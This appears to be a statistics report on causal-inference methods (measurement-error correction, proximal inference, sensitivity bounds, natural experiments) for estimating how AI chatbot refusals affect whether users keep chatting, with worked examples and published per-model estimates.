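Keeping only conversations with propensity scores between 10% and 90% leaves the 200 borderline ones, where the estimated loss is 5 points. The average loss over all 1,000 conversations is 7 points. Among refused conversations, it is 1.1 points, because most of them are plainly harmful. Among answered conversations, it would be 12.9 points. The trimmed estimate differs from all three averages, but it is useful to an operator who wants to make the model slightly stricter or more lenient, since that would mainly affect borderline requests.

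An analyst who wants only the effect on the treated can trim less. Estimating that effect requires answered conversations that resemble the refused ones, but not the reverse, so the plainly harmless requests can stay. The plainly harmful ones are still a problem because the model answered only 4 of the 400.

Matching on many features limits the estimate to texts that happen to have a close counterpart. This group is harder to describe than a trimmed sample, which has a known range of propensity scores. In a chat log, the matched texts would probably be short, common messages. Zhong and colleagues could treat an estimate from 0.29% of the treated posts as an estimate for all of them because their simulated effect was the same for everyone. If effects vary between users, an operator cannot generalize this way and needs to know which conversations remain after matching, as well as how many.

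## Treating messages and images as noisy measurements of the user

Every adjustment so far has compared conversations with similar embeddings. But if the text only partly reflects the trait that affected the decision, users who send the same message can still differ in that trait. This can happen when the model also used memory that the log doesn't keep.

A larger log doesn't solve this problem. Pearl (2012) explains in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* that the hidden trait can still vary when a noisy measurement of it is held fixed, so the trait still links the treatment to the outcome. This is why adjusting for the 90% accurate label in the thousand conversations gave a 16.2-point drop instead of a 5-point drop.

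The methods in this section use the label to work out the mix of user types among refused and answered conversations, rather than treating users with the same label as comparable.

### Undoing known errors

Of the 500 refused conversations, 130 carry the label "casual" and 370 the label "one-off". Let c and o be the true numbers of each type. If the label is right for 90% of each type, then

130 = 0.9c + 0.1o and 370 = 0.1c + 0.9o.

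The solution is c = (0.9 × 130 − 0.1 × 370)/0.8 = 100 and o = 400. The same calculation works for the users who continue and for the answered conversations:

| | Labelled casual | Labelled one-off | Recovered casual | Recovered one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 130 | 370 | 100 | 400 |
| of whom continue | 68.5 | 96.5 | 65 | 100 |
| Answered | 370 | 130 | 400 | 100 |
| of whom continue | 255 | 55 | 280 | 30 |

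The recovered counts match those in the original table of user types, so they again give the correct 5-point drop. The analyst knows how many casual users are in each group, but still doesn't know which users they are.

Pearl adapted this method from epidemiology. With more types, the analyst inverts a matrix of the probabilities of each label given each type. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.8 magnifies random variation, and it fails for a label that is right half the time, because the divisor is then zero. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, applied measurement-error methods to text classifiers, using simulated and Yelp data.

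The result depends heavily on the error rate the analyst assumes. If the label is right 90% of the time but the analyst assumes 95%, the corrected estimate is a 12.0-point drop. If the analyst assumes 85%, it is an 8.9-point gain. Assuming 80% would imply that about −12 answered one-off requesters continued. Pearl notes that impossible values like this show a conflict between the assumed error rates and the data. Assuming 85% or 95% gives no impossible values, so this check would not catch either mistake.

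The proxy can also be a list of numbers, such as an embedding. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) proves that one proxy is enough to identify the effect if the analyst knows how the trait generates it. The main condition is that the proxy equals a function of the trait plus independent noise, and that the function gives a different output for each value of the trait. Message length fails this condition if beginners and experts both write short messages while intermediate users write long ones. Length then can't separate beginners from experts, and no correction based on length alone can recover the effect in general.

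### Where the error rates come from

Pearl suggests measuring the trait accurately in a sample of the population. If the trait were a property of the text, such as its topic, staff could do this by reading a sample of messages. But rereading a message can't uncover a purpose or level of persistence that isn't evident in it, so the operator would have to ask the users or examine their account histories.

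A survey of 100 users of each type would estimate a 90% accuracy with a standard error of 3 points, which is too imprecise given how much a 5-point error matters. One-off requesters have also left by definition, so few would answer.

The validation sample must also represent the log. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenience sample can mislead when risky or widely seen content is harder to label. It recommends drawing the validation sample with the same probability design as the main sample. Rare traits, such as an intent to poison someone, are especially hard to label accurately. When 0.1% of items violate a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

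The calculation above also assumed the same error rates for refused and answered users. Suppose the label is still right for 90% of each type of user, but blunt wording both triggers refusals and leads to the label "one-off". The label might then be wrong for 20% of refused casual users and 7.5% of answered ones, and for 7.5% of refused one-off requesters and 20% of answered ones. An analyst who assumes a 10% error rate for everyone would estimate that refusals raise continuation by 2.8 points.

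Label errors are likely to differ by treatment and outcome whenever the label comes from the same message that the model read before refusing. Pearl's solution is to use a separate error rate for each combination of treatment and outcome, which requires a larger survey. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI-labelled treatments rather than confounders, similarly recommends having people who can't see the outcome audit the labels separately within cells of the data.

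One possible replacement for the survey is to combine several AI labels, as Egami and Shin (2026) do with three or more imperfect labels in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. They assume that the labels' errors are independent given the true label and recorded features of the text, which can include an embedding. This method suits questions such as whether a post accuses an official of corruption, because the answer is in the post, but it is less well suited to hidden traits of a user. Three models that read the same misleading message will tend to make the same mistake. If the analyst conditions on the entire message to remove the shared mistakes, the labels give no further information about its author. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that a model's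 repeated judgments of the same item are not independent.

### Two proxies instead of error rates

Kuroki and Pearl (2014) showed that an analyst can sometimes use two proxies to find the error rates without a survey. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) showed in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that an analyst can find the effect without learning the error rates. This approach is now called proximal causal inference.

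Let U be the hidden trait, T the treatment and Y the outcome, and call the two proxies A and B. The method has three conditions, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given":

- B ⊥ (A, T) | U. Among users with the same trait, B is unrelated to A and to the treatment.
- A ⊥ Y | (U, T). Among users with the same trait and treatment, A is unrelated to the outcome.
- Completeness. If E[g(U) | A, T] = 0 for every value of A and T, then g(U) = 0, and if E[g(A) | B, T] = 0 for every value of B and T, then g(A) = 0. In words, the proxies must reflect every difference in the trait.

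A can therefore directly affect the treatment but not the outcome, and B can directly affect the outcome but not the treatment. For a trait with several categories, completeness requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the trait. With two categories, completeness holds if A and B are correlated among refused users and among answered users, which the analyst can check.

To see the method work, let A be the 90% accurate label from before and let B be a second label, right 80% of the time, whose errors are unrelated to A's. The analyst knows neither accuracy and sees only this:

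| | Conversations | B = casual | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, A = casual | 130 | 61.5% | 52.7% |
| Refused, A = one-off | 370 | 21.6% | 26.1% |
| Answered, A = casual | 370 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Answered, A = one-off | 130 | 38.5% | 42.3% |

Across the whole log, B is "casual" for 50% of users. Among the refused, the analyst finds the weights on the two A groups that reproduce this 50%:

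weight on A = casual: (50 − 21.6)/(61.5 − 21.6) = 0.711.

The other group gets a weight of 0.289. B depends only on the user's type, so weights that match B's share in the whole log also match the true mix of types. If the model refused everyone, the share continuing would be 0.711 × 52.7% + 0.289 × 26.1% = 45%. If it answered everyone, the weights would be 0.289 and 0.711, and the share would be 50%. The difference is 5 percentage points, which is correct.

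The second proxy, B, helps only because its errors are separate from A's. If B were a copy of A, its share would be 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Both weights would then be 0.5, and the method would return the same 16.2-point drop as ordinary adjustment.

For continuous proxies, the analyst looks for a "bridge" function h(B, T) whose average, at each value of A and T, equals the average outcome. Averaging h over everyone's B then gives the average outcome under each treatment. Finding h is difficult because small errors in the inputs can cause large errors in the solution, especially when the input is an image.

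### Two texts from the same person

In *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) obtain both proxies from text. They take two separate pieces of text about the same person, both written before the treatment, and apply a different zero-shot model (one with no training examples for the task) to each. Each model classifies the person as having or not having the hidden trait.

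Reading one text twice breaks the method's first condition, because a misleading phrase affects both answers. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, using a few random numbers in place of text:

| Texts | Models | Odds ratio between proxies (95% interval) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 |
| Two | Two | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 |
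| One | One | About 10¹⁶ | 1.430 |
| One | Two | 7.9 to 8.4 | 1.407 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the two proxies agree and is 1 if they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues use it as a check because the conditions involve an unobserved trait. An odds ratio near 1 suggests that at least one proxy is uninformative, while a very high one suggests that the proxies share something besides the trait. The researchers stop the analysis unless the whole interval for the odds ratio lies between 1 and a limit the analyst chooses, which they set at 2.

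They also used hospital notes, with real diagnoses as the hidden trait and simulated treatments and outcomes. Two language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, judged whether each patient probably had the condition. Echocardiogram and radiology notes passed the check for coronary artery disease, as did echocardiogram and nursing notes for heart failure. Both estimates had low bias, and their intervals contained the true effect. Radiology and nursing notes failed the check for coronary artery disease, and that estimate was biased. Some of those patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that influenced both notes. Using one model for both notes also increased the bias, perhaps because its answers depended more on its training than on the notes.

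The upper limit on the odds ratio is hard to set because a high value can mean either that the proxies share errors or that both are accurate. In the thousand conversations, proxies A and B meet every condition, but their odds ratio is 8.1, so a limit of 2 would reject them. In the simulation, a pair of invalid proxies had almost the same odds ratio. The analyst has to know roughly how accurate the proxies are to tell these cases apart.

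### Can a message and its image be the two proxies?

A conversation with an attached image seems to supply two proxies. In the earlier pill bottle example, let A be a reading of the message and B a reading of the photo.

B, the photo, must not affect the treatment except through the user's type. This condition fails when the model sees the photo, because it may refuse based on the drug's name. Swapping the roles of the photo and the message doesn't help because the model also reads the message. The condition could hold if the assignment rule never used the image, as when staff ban accounts based on earlier flags, or when a text-only filter also considers account history.

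The two readings must also be unrelated among users of the same type. But people write the text to fit the picture. A casual user who photographs a pill bottle asks about pills, and one who photographs a broken tap asks about plumbing. If the topic affects both readings, their errors will be related. Suppose B repeats A in a random half of the thousand conversations and is the separate 80% accurate reading in the rest. The two-proxy estimate becomes a 13.0-point drop, much closer to the 16.2-point drop from ordinary adjustment than to the true 5-point drop.

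A must not affect the outcome directly either. A question about a dose may need only one answer, while a request for a lesson plan invites follow-ups from any type of user.

Adjusting for the topic could reduce the last two problems, since the conditions would then need to hold only among users with the same recorded context. But as the topic categories become finer, messages within each category vary less, so they provide less information about the type of user.

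Completeness is also doubtful. If purpose, skill and persistence each have two levels, there are eight types of user, so two yes-or-no readings are not enough. A photo may reveal purpose but nothing about persistence.

Earlier conversations are more promising. If the same person asked about taxes in March and recipes in June, separate readings of those two conversations might satisfy the conditions for estimating the effect of a refusal in July. But if memory is on, an earlier conversation could affect the refusal, in which case it could serve only as A. Most users in public logs have too few conversations for this approach. Requiring two earlier conversations would also exclude most one-off requesters, the group that caused the confounding.

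### Proxies whose roles nobody knows

With many candidate proxies, some may satisfy the conditions even if the analyst doesn't know which. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) uses a median across candidates, which works in a linear model when more than half are valid. This protects against a few invalid proxies but not against a flaw that most candidates share, such as coming from the same message.

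*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) divides the proxy into blocks and holds one out. The method compresses the remaining blocks into a summary, chosen so that treated and untreated cases with the same summary look alike on the held-out block, and the analyst then adjusts for that summary. The held-out block must not affect the treatment and must reflect the parts of the hidden trait that matter for the outcome. If nobody knows which block qualifies, the method tries many divisions and takes the largest group of similar estimates.

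In one of Jung's tests, each proxy was an image of a room whose viewing angle encoded a number. The true effect was 1, and the method's average error was 0.019, compared with 0.29 for a network that adjusted for all the pixels. But the method first used a separate network that read every angle correctly, so the test is little evidence of how well it works on images whose relevant content is unknown. Another test divided a chest X-ray into five blocks and simulated a mark left by the treatment in one of them. The method excluded that block in all 50 data sets, with an average error of 0.14 instead of 0.27.

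A refusal can't affect an image that the user sent before it. But in a chat log, the model processes the whole image, so every block may affect the refusal, and there may be no valid block to hold out.

### Networks that infer the hidden trait

Latent-variable models try to infer the trait directly. The best known is CEVAE, the causal effect variational autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2017. One part of the network converts the proxies, treatment and outcome into a short list of hidden numbers, and other parts reconstruct all three from that list. After training, the analyst adjusts for the hidden numbers as if they were the trait.

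Those numbers need not match the trait. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether CEVAE approaches the right answer as the data grow. It did when every relationship was linear and every variable normally distributed. When the true trait had two categories but the model assumed a normal distribution, CEVAE's estimates were reasonable but never reached the right answer, while Miao and colleagues' formula did reach it.

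A more serious failure occurred when Rissanen and Marttinen included near-copies of two proxies. Reconstructing the proxies then improved the model's training objective more than representing what caused them, so the model gave the same estimate as ordinary adjustment for the proxies. Halving the weight on reconstruction fixed this. Embeddings also contain many numbers that carry overlapping information, but an analyst wouldn't know how much to reduce the weight.

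When the proxies were images of handwritten digits, the estimates didn't stabilize under the standard image weight. Reducing that weight to 0.05 gave almost exactly the true effect, but 0.1 and 0.01 did not. Rissanen and Marttinen could identify the best weight only because they knew the true effect.

*Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations For Causal Effect Estimation With Unstructured Proxies* (Deshpande, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of model to combinations of text and images. It assumes that the text and image are independent given the hidden trait, which fails when a user writes the text to fit the picture. Its proof also requires the model to recover the true joint distribution of the data and the trait, and we can't confirm that from logs. In the paper's introductory test with images of digits, the true effect and the raw difference between treated and untreated cases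 are both zero, so the model's small errors there don't show that it removed any confounding.

### Full records for training, text only in use

An operator might survey some users to learn their true type, then want to predict the effect of a refusal on a new user from that user's message alone. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) studies the medical version of this problem, in which a model is trained on detailed patient records but later has only a patient's description of their symptoms as input.

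Comparing treated and untreated patients with similar descriptions is biased for the usual reason. The right prediction for a description is the average effect among the patients who would write it:

effect given the text = E[effect given the full record | text].

In the earlier variation, a refusal lowers continuation by 10 points among casual users and has no effect on one-off requesters. Of the users labelled "casual", 90% really are casual, so the average effect for that label is a 9-point drop. For the label "one-off", it is a 1-point drop. Comparing refused and answered users with the same label would instead give drops of 18.1 points for "casual" and 11.5 points for "one-off".

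Ma and colleagues' method has three stages:

1. Use the full records to fit the propensity score and outcome regression, and calculate each patient's doubly robust contribution.
2. Have a language model write the description that each patient might give.
3. Train a model to predict the contributions from embeddings of these descriptions.

In tests on a stroke trial and a hospital database with partly simulated data, the method's errors in predicting individual effects were 0.116 and 0.179, compared with 0.192 and 0.274 for the best method trained on text alone. It remained more accurate with different prompts or when an older language model wrote the descriptions.

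The tests used generated text for both training and evaluation, so they don't show how well the method works on messages from real patients. An operator could avoid this problem by using the messages the surveyed users sent. But the survey would have to measure every confounder, and its respondents would have to resemble the users whose messages the operator later scores.

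## Bounding and testing for what the embedding misses

Most operators have only an embedding and an adjusted estimate, without a survey of their users' true types or two proxies with separate errors. They can't tell from the log whether the embedding is sufficient, but they can calculate how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, and look for signs that the adjustment has failed.

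The embedding may lack information because the log never contained it or because the encoder dropped it. The tools differ in which problem they address.

### Rosenbaum's Gamma

Suppose an analyst pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose message has nearly the same embedding. If the embedding contains every confounder, the two users in a pair had about the same odds of a refusal, but a trait the embedding misses could make those odds unequal. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ) is the largest factor by which the odds may differ within a pair. At Γ = 2, one user's odds of a refusal may be up to twice the other's, so the chance that this user was the one refused is at most Γ/(1 + Γ), or two thirds.

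Say there are 300 pairs. In 200 of them, both users did the same thing afterwards, so these pairs are no evidence of a difference. In 65 of the other 100, the refused user left and the answered user continued, and in 35 it was the other way round. Refusals therefore seem to lower continuation by 30/300, or 10 percentage points. If refusals had no effect, one user in each of the 100 pairs would have left anyway, and without hidden confounding that user would be equally likely to be the refused or the answered one. A hidden trait that makes people both more likely to leave and more likely to meet a refusal would make a 65–35 split less surprising:

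| Γ | Largest chance that the user who left was the refused one | Chance of 65 or more such pairs in 100 if refusals have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 | 57% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% |

By the usual 5% standard, a hidden trait that multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.3 could explain the whole result. Kireyev treats a result as suggestive at best if this multiplier is below 1.5 and as strong if it is at least 3. Six of the 13 main estimates have multipliers above 3.

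The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it lets the hidden trait predict almost perfectly which user in a pair will leave. But a high value doesn't mean little confounding. In a very large log with the same proportions as the thousand conversations, pairing refused and answered users at random would give a value of 3.3 for the raw 29-point gap, most of which is bias, while pairing users of the same type would give only 1.3 for the correct 5-point effect. The raw gap gets the higher value because it is larger. Being a one-off requester multiplies the odds of a refusal by 16 in that example, far more than the 3.3 needed to explain the gap away. The value is therefore informative only when compared with how strongly a plausible hidden trait could affect refusals.

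Γ covers both what the encoder drops from a message and what the message never contained. Two of Kireyev's matched pairs suggest a way to separate them. In one, two users sent exactly the same request for a violent gangster's speech, and the model refused only one. The encoder can't have dropped a difference between identical messages, so any confounder would have to come from outside the message. In the other, the model refused to suggest something bad to say when cursing at neighbors but answered a request for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. The embeddings had a similarity of 0.90 (the maximum is 1), but the model may have reacted to the difference in wording. With enough exact duplicates, an analyst could calculate Γ for those pairs alone to examine only the information missing from the message.

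### An interval for the true effect

Γ limits how strongly a confounder affects the treatment and assumes the worst about the outcome. The product form of the bias, ρ × C_Y × C_D × S, lets an analyst limit both. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues estimate S from the data, choose upper limits for the other three factors, and conclude that the true effect lies in

estimate ± (limit on ρ) × (limit on C_Y) × (limit on C_D) × S.

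C_Y and C_D are easier to think about as shares between 0 and 1. C_Y² is already the share of the leftover outcome variance that the omitted information would explain. For C_D, let r be the share of the full-context balancing weight's average square that the embedding misses. Then C_D² = r/(1 − r).

Adjusting for the 90% accurate label in the thousand conversations gave an estimated loss of 16.2 points, with S = 1.056. The true type would explain 5.6% of the leftover outcome variance, and the label misses 16.8% of the average squared weight. An analyst who set the limits at exactly these two values, with ρ = 1, would get an interval from a 27.4-point loss to a 5.0-point loss, which only just reaches the true effect. An analyst who judged that both shares were at most 1% would get an interval from a 17.3-point loss to a 15.1-point loss, which excludes the true effect because the formula can't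 correct badly judged limits.

The ends of the interval are estimates, so they need confidence limits. For 95% confidence, the analyst moves each end outward by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. This is enough for a wide interval because the true effect can't be close to both ends, so only one limit could plausibly exclude it. With a narrow interval, 1.96 is safer. If the log had 100,000 conversations in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.35 points and the confidence limits would be losses of about 28.0 and 4.4 points.

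The interval accounts for information missing from the embedding, relative to whatever the analyst counts as the full context. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues define this as the original text or image, so their interval accounts for what the encoder dropped, and they assume the original would have been enough. The same formula applies if the full context includes the user's purpose and persistence, but the limits must then allow for information that was never in the log.

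A common summary is the robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both the intervention and the outcome that omitted information would need to explain for the interval to reach some threshold. In the label example, the robustness value for zero loss is 14.2%, ignoring sampling error, even though 11.2 of the 16.2 points of estimated loss are bias. A robustness value calculated for zero indicates whether there is likely to be an effect at all, but is much less informative about its size.

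### Calibrating the limits by deleting something

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues help choose the limits by deleting information they have and measuring how much is lost. They demonstrate this on 186,335 weekly Amazon price changes for 7,725 clothing and shoe products, using a demand index based on each product's sales rank as the outcome. The estimated response to a 1% price rise was close to −1.15% for every combination of text, images and attributes, and they ask whether omitted information could have moved it above −0.605%. Above that threshold, a 1% price rise would reduce sales by less than 1% once ranks are converted to sales.

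Their main calculation starts from an estimate of −1.129%, which uses all the information and encoders tuned separately for the outcome and the weight. They then delete the images and attributes, leaving only the text. The outcome gain, which is the share of the remaining outcome variance that the deleted information had explained, was only 0.0017. The weight gain, which is the proportion by which the deleted information had raised the average squared weight, was 0.018. Omitted information of the same strength could move the estimate by only about 0.02 points. For the upper confidence limit to reach the threshold, omitted information would need a share of 13.2% for both the outcome and the weight, or 20.4 times the strength of the images and attributes, even with ρ = 1. The size of the response is less certain, since shares of 5% would widen the interval to between −1.309% and −0.949%.

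This benchmark was available under only one of the three procedures they compared. With untuned encoders, and with one encoder tuned for both purposes, the weights fitted to the text alone scored better on held-out data than those fitted to everything. Extra information can't make the best possible weights worse, because they need not depend on it, so this result must come from estimation error. The measured weight gains were −0.009 and −0.004, and C_D is undefined for both because a negative gain would make its square negative. These errors are not much smaller than the gain of 0.018 measured under the remaining procedure, so that gain may be imprecise too.

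The result also depends on what is deleted. In a further analysis, with encoders selected on a separate sample, deleting the text gave an outcome gain of 0.0116 and a weight gain of about 0.025. By the same formulas, omitted information would need to be only about eight times as strong as the text to reach the threshold.

The benchmark relies on the deleted information being a fair guide to what is still missing. For a chat log, an analyst might delete the images and assume that everything still missing is at most a few times as strong. But if the images reveal nothing about how easily users give up, the outcome gain will be close to zero, and even 20 times that gain will be small, however much persistence matters. The gain will also be small if few messages include an image.

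Deleting user information, such as account age or past activity, would be a better guide. The method works on the thousand conversations, where conditions are good. Deleting the 90% accurate label gives gains of 0.063 and 0.30. If the analyst assumes that the omitted information is as strong as the label, the interval runs from a 33.6-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. This interval contains the true effect because the label and the omitted information concern the same trait, but it is too wide to be very useful.

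### Looking for evidence of failure

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. For example, a refusal today can't change how much someone used the system last week, so if the adjustment worked, refused and answered users should have similar past activity.

Suppose 60% of casual users and 20% of one-off requesters in the thousand conversations had also used the system the week before. After adjusting for the 90% accurate label, past use is still 11.2 points lower among refused users. This gap shows that the adjustment failed. It equals the bias in the main estimate only because the two types differ by 40 points in both past use and continuation. If they differed by 10 points in past use, the gap would be 2.8 points, but the bias would still be 11.2 points.

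A negative control can detect information related to past activity, whether it was absent from the log or dropped by the encoder. If the model refuses on wording alone, adjusting for wording would leave no gap in past use, so the adjustment would correctly pass the test even though wording reveals little about the user. But passing is weak evidence about traits that past activity doesn't reflect, such as the purpose of a single request. The test also requires accounts or some other link between conversations. If the adjustment fails, the analyst should add past activity to it, and will then need a different negative control to test the new estimate.

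Agreement between estimators is much weaker evidence. Kireyev compares two matching estimators and two doubly robust ones, and points out that all four assume the embedding and moderation score contain every confounder, so their agreement can't support that assumption. With the 90% accurate label, matching, weighting, outcome regression and the doubly robust formula would all give the same wrong answer of 16.2 points. Disagreement is more useful because it can show that a model fits badly or that the estimators measure effects for different groups of users.

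When features are readable, an analyst can also check whether they relate to the expected confounder. Zhong and colleagues had a language model describe the sparse features that their procedure selected. When the confounder was whether a newsgroup post was about computers, religion or something else, the selected features included references to Bible passages and to PC hardware standards. An analyst who expected the confounder to be a user's purpose but found only features about formatting would have reason to distrust the adjustment.

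Finding the expected features proves little, however. In the test with EU laws, the researchers found features for all five subject areas, yet the doubly robust estimate based on the sparse features kept nearly half the original bias. The number of selected features was also unstable, ranging from 22 to 109 across ten simulations of the three-way newsgroup test. And the check can't find a trait that the text doesn't reveal.

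The most direct check is a randomized experiment on the same kind of conversations. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses a randomized trial to calculate a lower bound on the strength of confounding in observational data. Such a bound can reveal confounding that the adjustment missed, but it can't rule out remaining confounding, because errors in opposite directions may cancel in the average. An experiment on harmless requests would also provide little evidence about confounding among harmful ones.

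### Creating confounding from a randomized trial

A trial can also test a whole adjustment procedure. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, discard part of a trial's data so that the rest looks like a confounded log. The trial's own result then serves as the correct answer. The steps are:

1. Choose a recorded trait that is related to the outcome.
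2. Choose how likely each kind of person should be to have received the treatment in the new data.
3. For each person, divide the chosen probability of the treatment they received by its probability in the trial.
4. Keep each person with a probability proportional to this ratio, scaled so that it never exceeds 1.
5. Hide the trait, adjust for the text, and compare the estimate with the trial's result.

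Suppose an experiment randomly refused half of 800 casual users and half of 800 one-off requesters. To make the refusal rates 20% and 80%, the analyst keeps all the answered casual users and refused one-off requesters, and a random quarter of the rest. This leaves 400 answered and 100 refused casual users, and 100 answered and 400 refused one-off requesters, which are the thousand conversations from the start of this report. The raw gap is again 29 points, but the analyst knows from the experiment that the true effect is 5.

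An earlier procedure, from *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020), draws a treatment for each person from the chosen probabilities and keeps the people whose actual treatment matches the draw. This works when the trial treated half of its participants. If the trial had refused only 30%, the procedure would keep 62% of casual users and 38% of one-off requesters. The resulting data would have a different mix of users from the trial, and possibly a different average effect. In a simulation of a trial that treated 30%, with a true effect of 2.5, Keith and colleagues found an average error of 0.222 with the earlier procedure and 0.009 with theirs.

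They also applied their method to a real trial with 69,675 observations from an academic search engine. The treatment put the button for an "enhanced reader" ahead of the one for a PDF reader, and the outcome was whether the visitor clicked the enhanced reader. For the main test, they used 4,379 observations of physics and medicine papers, where the treatment raised the click rate by 9.6 percentage points. They made the field of study a confounder, then hid it from the estimators and gave them word counts from each paper's title and abstract instead.

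Without adjustment, the average error was 21% of the true effect. Adjusting for the actual field reduced it to 12%, and the doubly robust estimator with boosted trees did about as well. With linear models, the error was 47% for weighting alone and 146% for outcome regression alone, so adjusting made the estimate worse. The linear models and the trees predicted both treatment and outcome about equally well on held-out data, so ordinary prediction checks would not have revealed the difference. Only 7% of visitors clicked, which left the outcome models few clicks to learn from.

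Trees did better than linear models here, unlike in Schulte and colleagues' film-review test. This may be because each word count has a meaning of its own, unlike the arbitrary axes of an embedding.

### What semi-synthetic tests leave out

Few operators have a suitable trial, so most tests use real texts or images with simulated treatments or outcomes. Veitch and colleagues simulated outcomes from the subreddit where a comment appeared, or from whether a paper's title contained buzzwords such as "deep" or "neural", after checking that these labels were related to the text. The film-review and newsgroup tests used sentiment and topic. A careful reader could infer most of these labels from the text, so the tests mainly show whether the encoder preserves them and the learner can use them. They don't show whether real users reveal their purpose or persistence in a message.

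Researchers who simulate data also make many choices, including how strong the confounding is and whether the effect is the same for everyone. Keith and colleagues warn that these choices can favor a researcher's own method, even unintentionally. Subsampling a trial leaves fewer choices because the outcomes are real. But Keith and colleagues' trial shares the main limitation of the simulations, since the text predicted the field of study almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1.

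Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the text lacks part of the confounder. They trained a model to predict the real treatment from the text, mixed its predictions with random numbers, and used the mixture to simulate both treatment and outcome. The adjustment became less accurate as the random part grew, though it still improved on the unadjusted comparison at every level tested. In a real log, nobody knows how much of the confounder is missing from the text.

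An operator could make either kind of test more relevant by choosing a confounder recorded outside the text, such as how often a user had rephrased refused requests. The operator could use that trait to subsample an experiment on harmless requests, then hide it and test whether the messages contain enough information about persistence to remove the bias it causes. The result would apply only to that trait and to users who send harmless requests, but the test would use real users' messages and reactions to refusals.

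## Refusals: using the model's own randomness as an experiment

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a message in one conversation and answer the same message in another. Kireyev treats this as a natural experiment, in which chance, rather than a researcher, assigns the treatment. For example, the request for an invented *Encanto* episode appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once. If only this randomness determined which conversation got the answer, getting it was unrelated to the user's patience.

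The message then contains everything that affected the chance of a refusal, as long as the model version, settings and hidden instructions stay the same. Kireyev's main estimates also require the embedding to preserve all of that information.

### Nineteen cells and thirteen estimates

Kireyev studied 15 models using 354,127 English-language conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and analyzed each model separately in each pool of conversations. Four GPT models appear in two pools, so there are 19 model-pool cells: nine from LMSYS, three from a general WildChat sample, and seven from a WildChat sample that Kireyev enriched with risky messages. The analysis covers only conversations whose first message has a moderation score above 0.01, because refusals are more common there.

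Kireyev adjusts for the first message's embedding and moderation score, and estimates the effect on the treated (here, on whether refused users write again) in four ways:

- Score matching pairs a refused conversation with an answered one whose moderation score is within 0.1, whatever the two are about. One such pair sets a request for Python code to destroy the world beside an exam question about the facial nerve.
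- Embedding matching also requires the embeddings to have a similarity of at least 0.7, and the scores to be within 0.01.
- The doubly robust estimator uses every conversation in the risky pool, with five-fold cross-fitting and boosted trees. It clips propensity scores to between 0.02 and 0.98. This is the main estimate.
- A trimmed version of the same estimator drops conversations with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9.

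Kireyev keeps a cell only if it has at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among the refused conversations, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 percentage points. Thirteen cells pass and six fail, five of them because they have too few refusals. The sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat, has 1,608 refusals, but it refused 68% of its risky pool, and nearly half of that pool has a fitted refusal probability above 90%. Its estimated loss is 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide, and trimming changes the estimate to 18.0. Kireyev points out that the models an operator most wants to audit may be the ones whose logs are least informative.

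The width rule is less strict than it sounds, because Kireyev applied it before allowing for users who contribute many conversations. The final intervals allow for these users where the log identifies users, and four of the 13 are wider than 12 points. The interval for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is 22 points wide, almost as wide as the one that disqualified Llama-2-13b-chat.

### The size of the loss

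The last column of the table below gives approximate estimates of how many refused users would have continued if the model had answered. These estimates follow from Kireyev's calculations about labelling errors, which depend on the same rates.

| Model and pool | Refusals | Effect of a refusal in points (95% interval) | Would continue after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 884 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 34% |
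| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 5,943 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 27% |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 600 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 2,311 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 31% |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 540 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 18% |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 537 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 30% |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 1,952 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 10% |
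| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | 766 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | 15% |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 898 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 11% |
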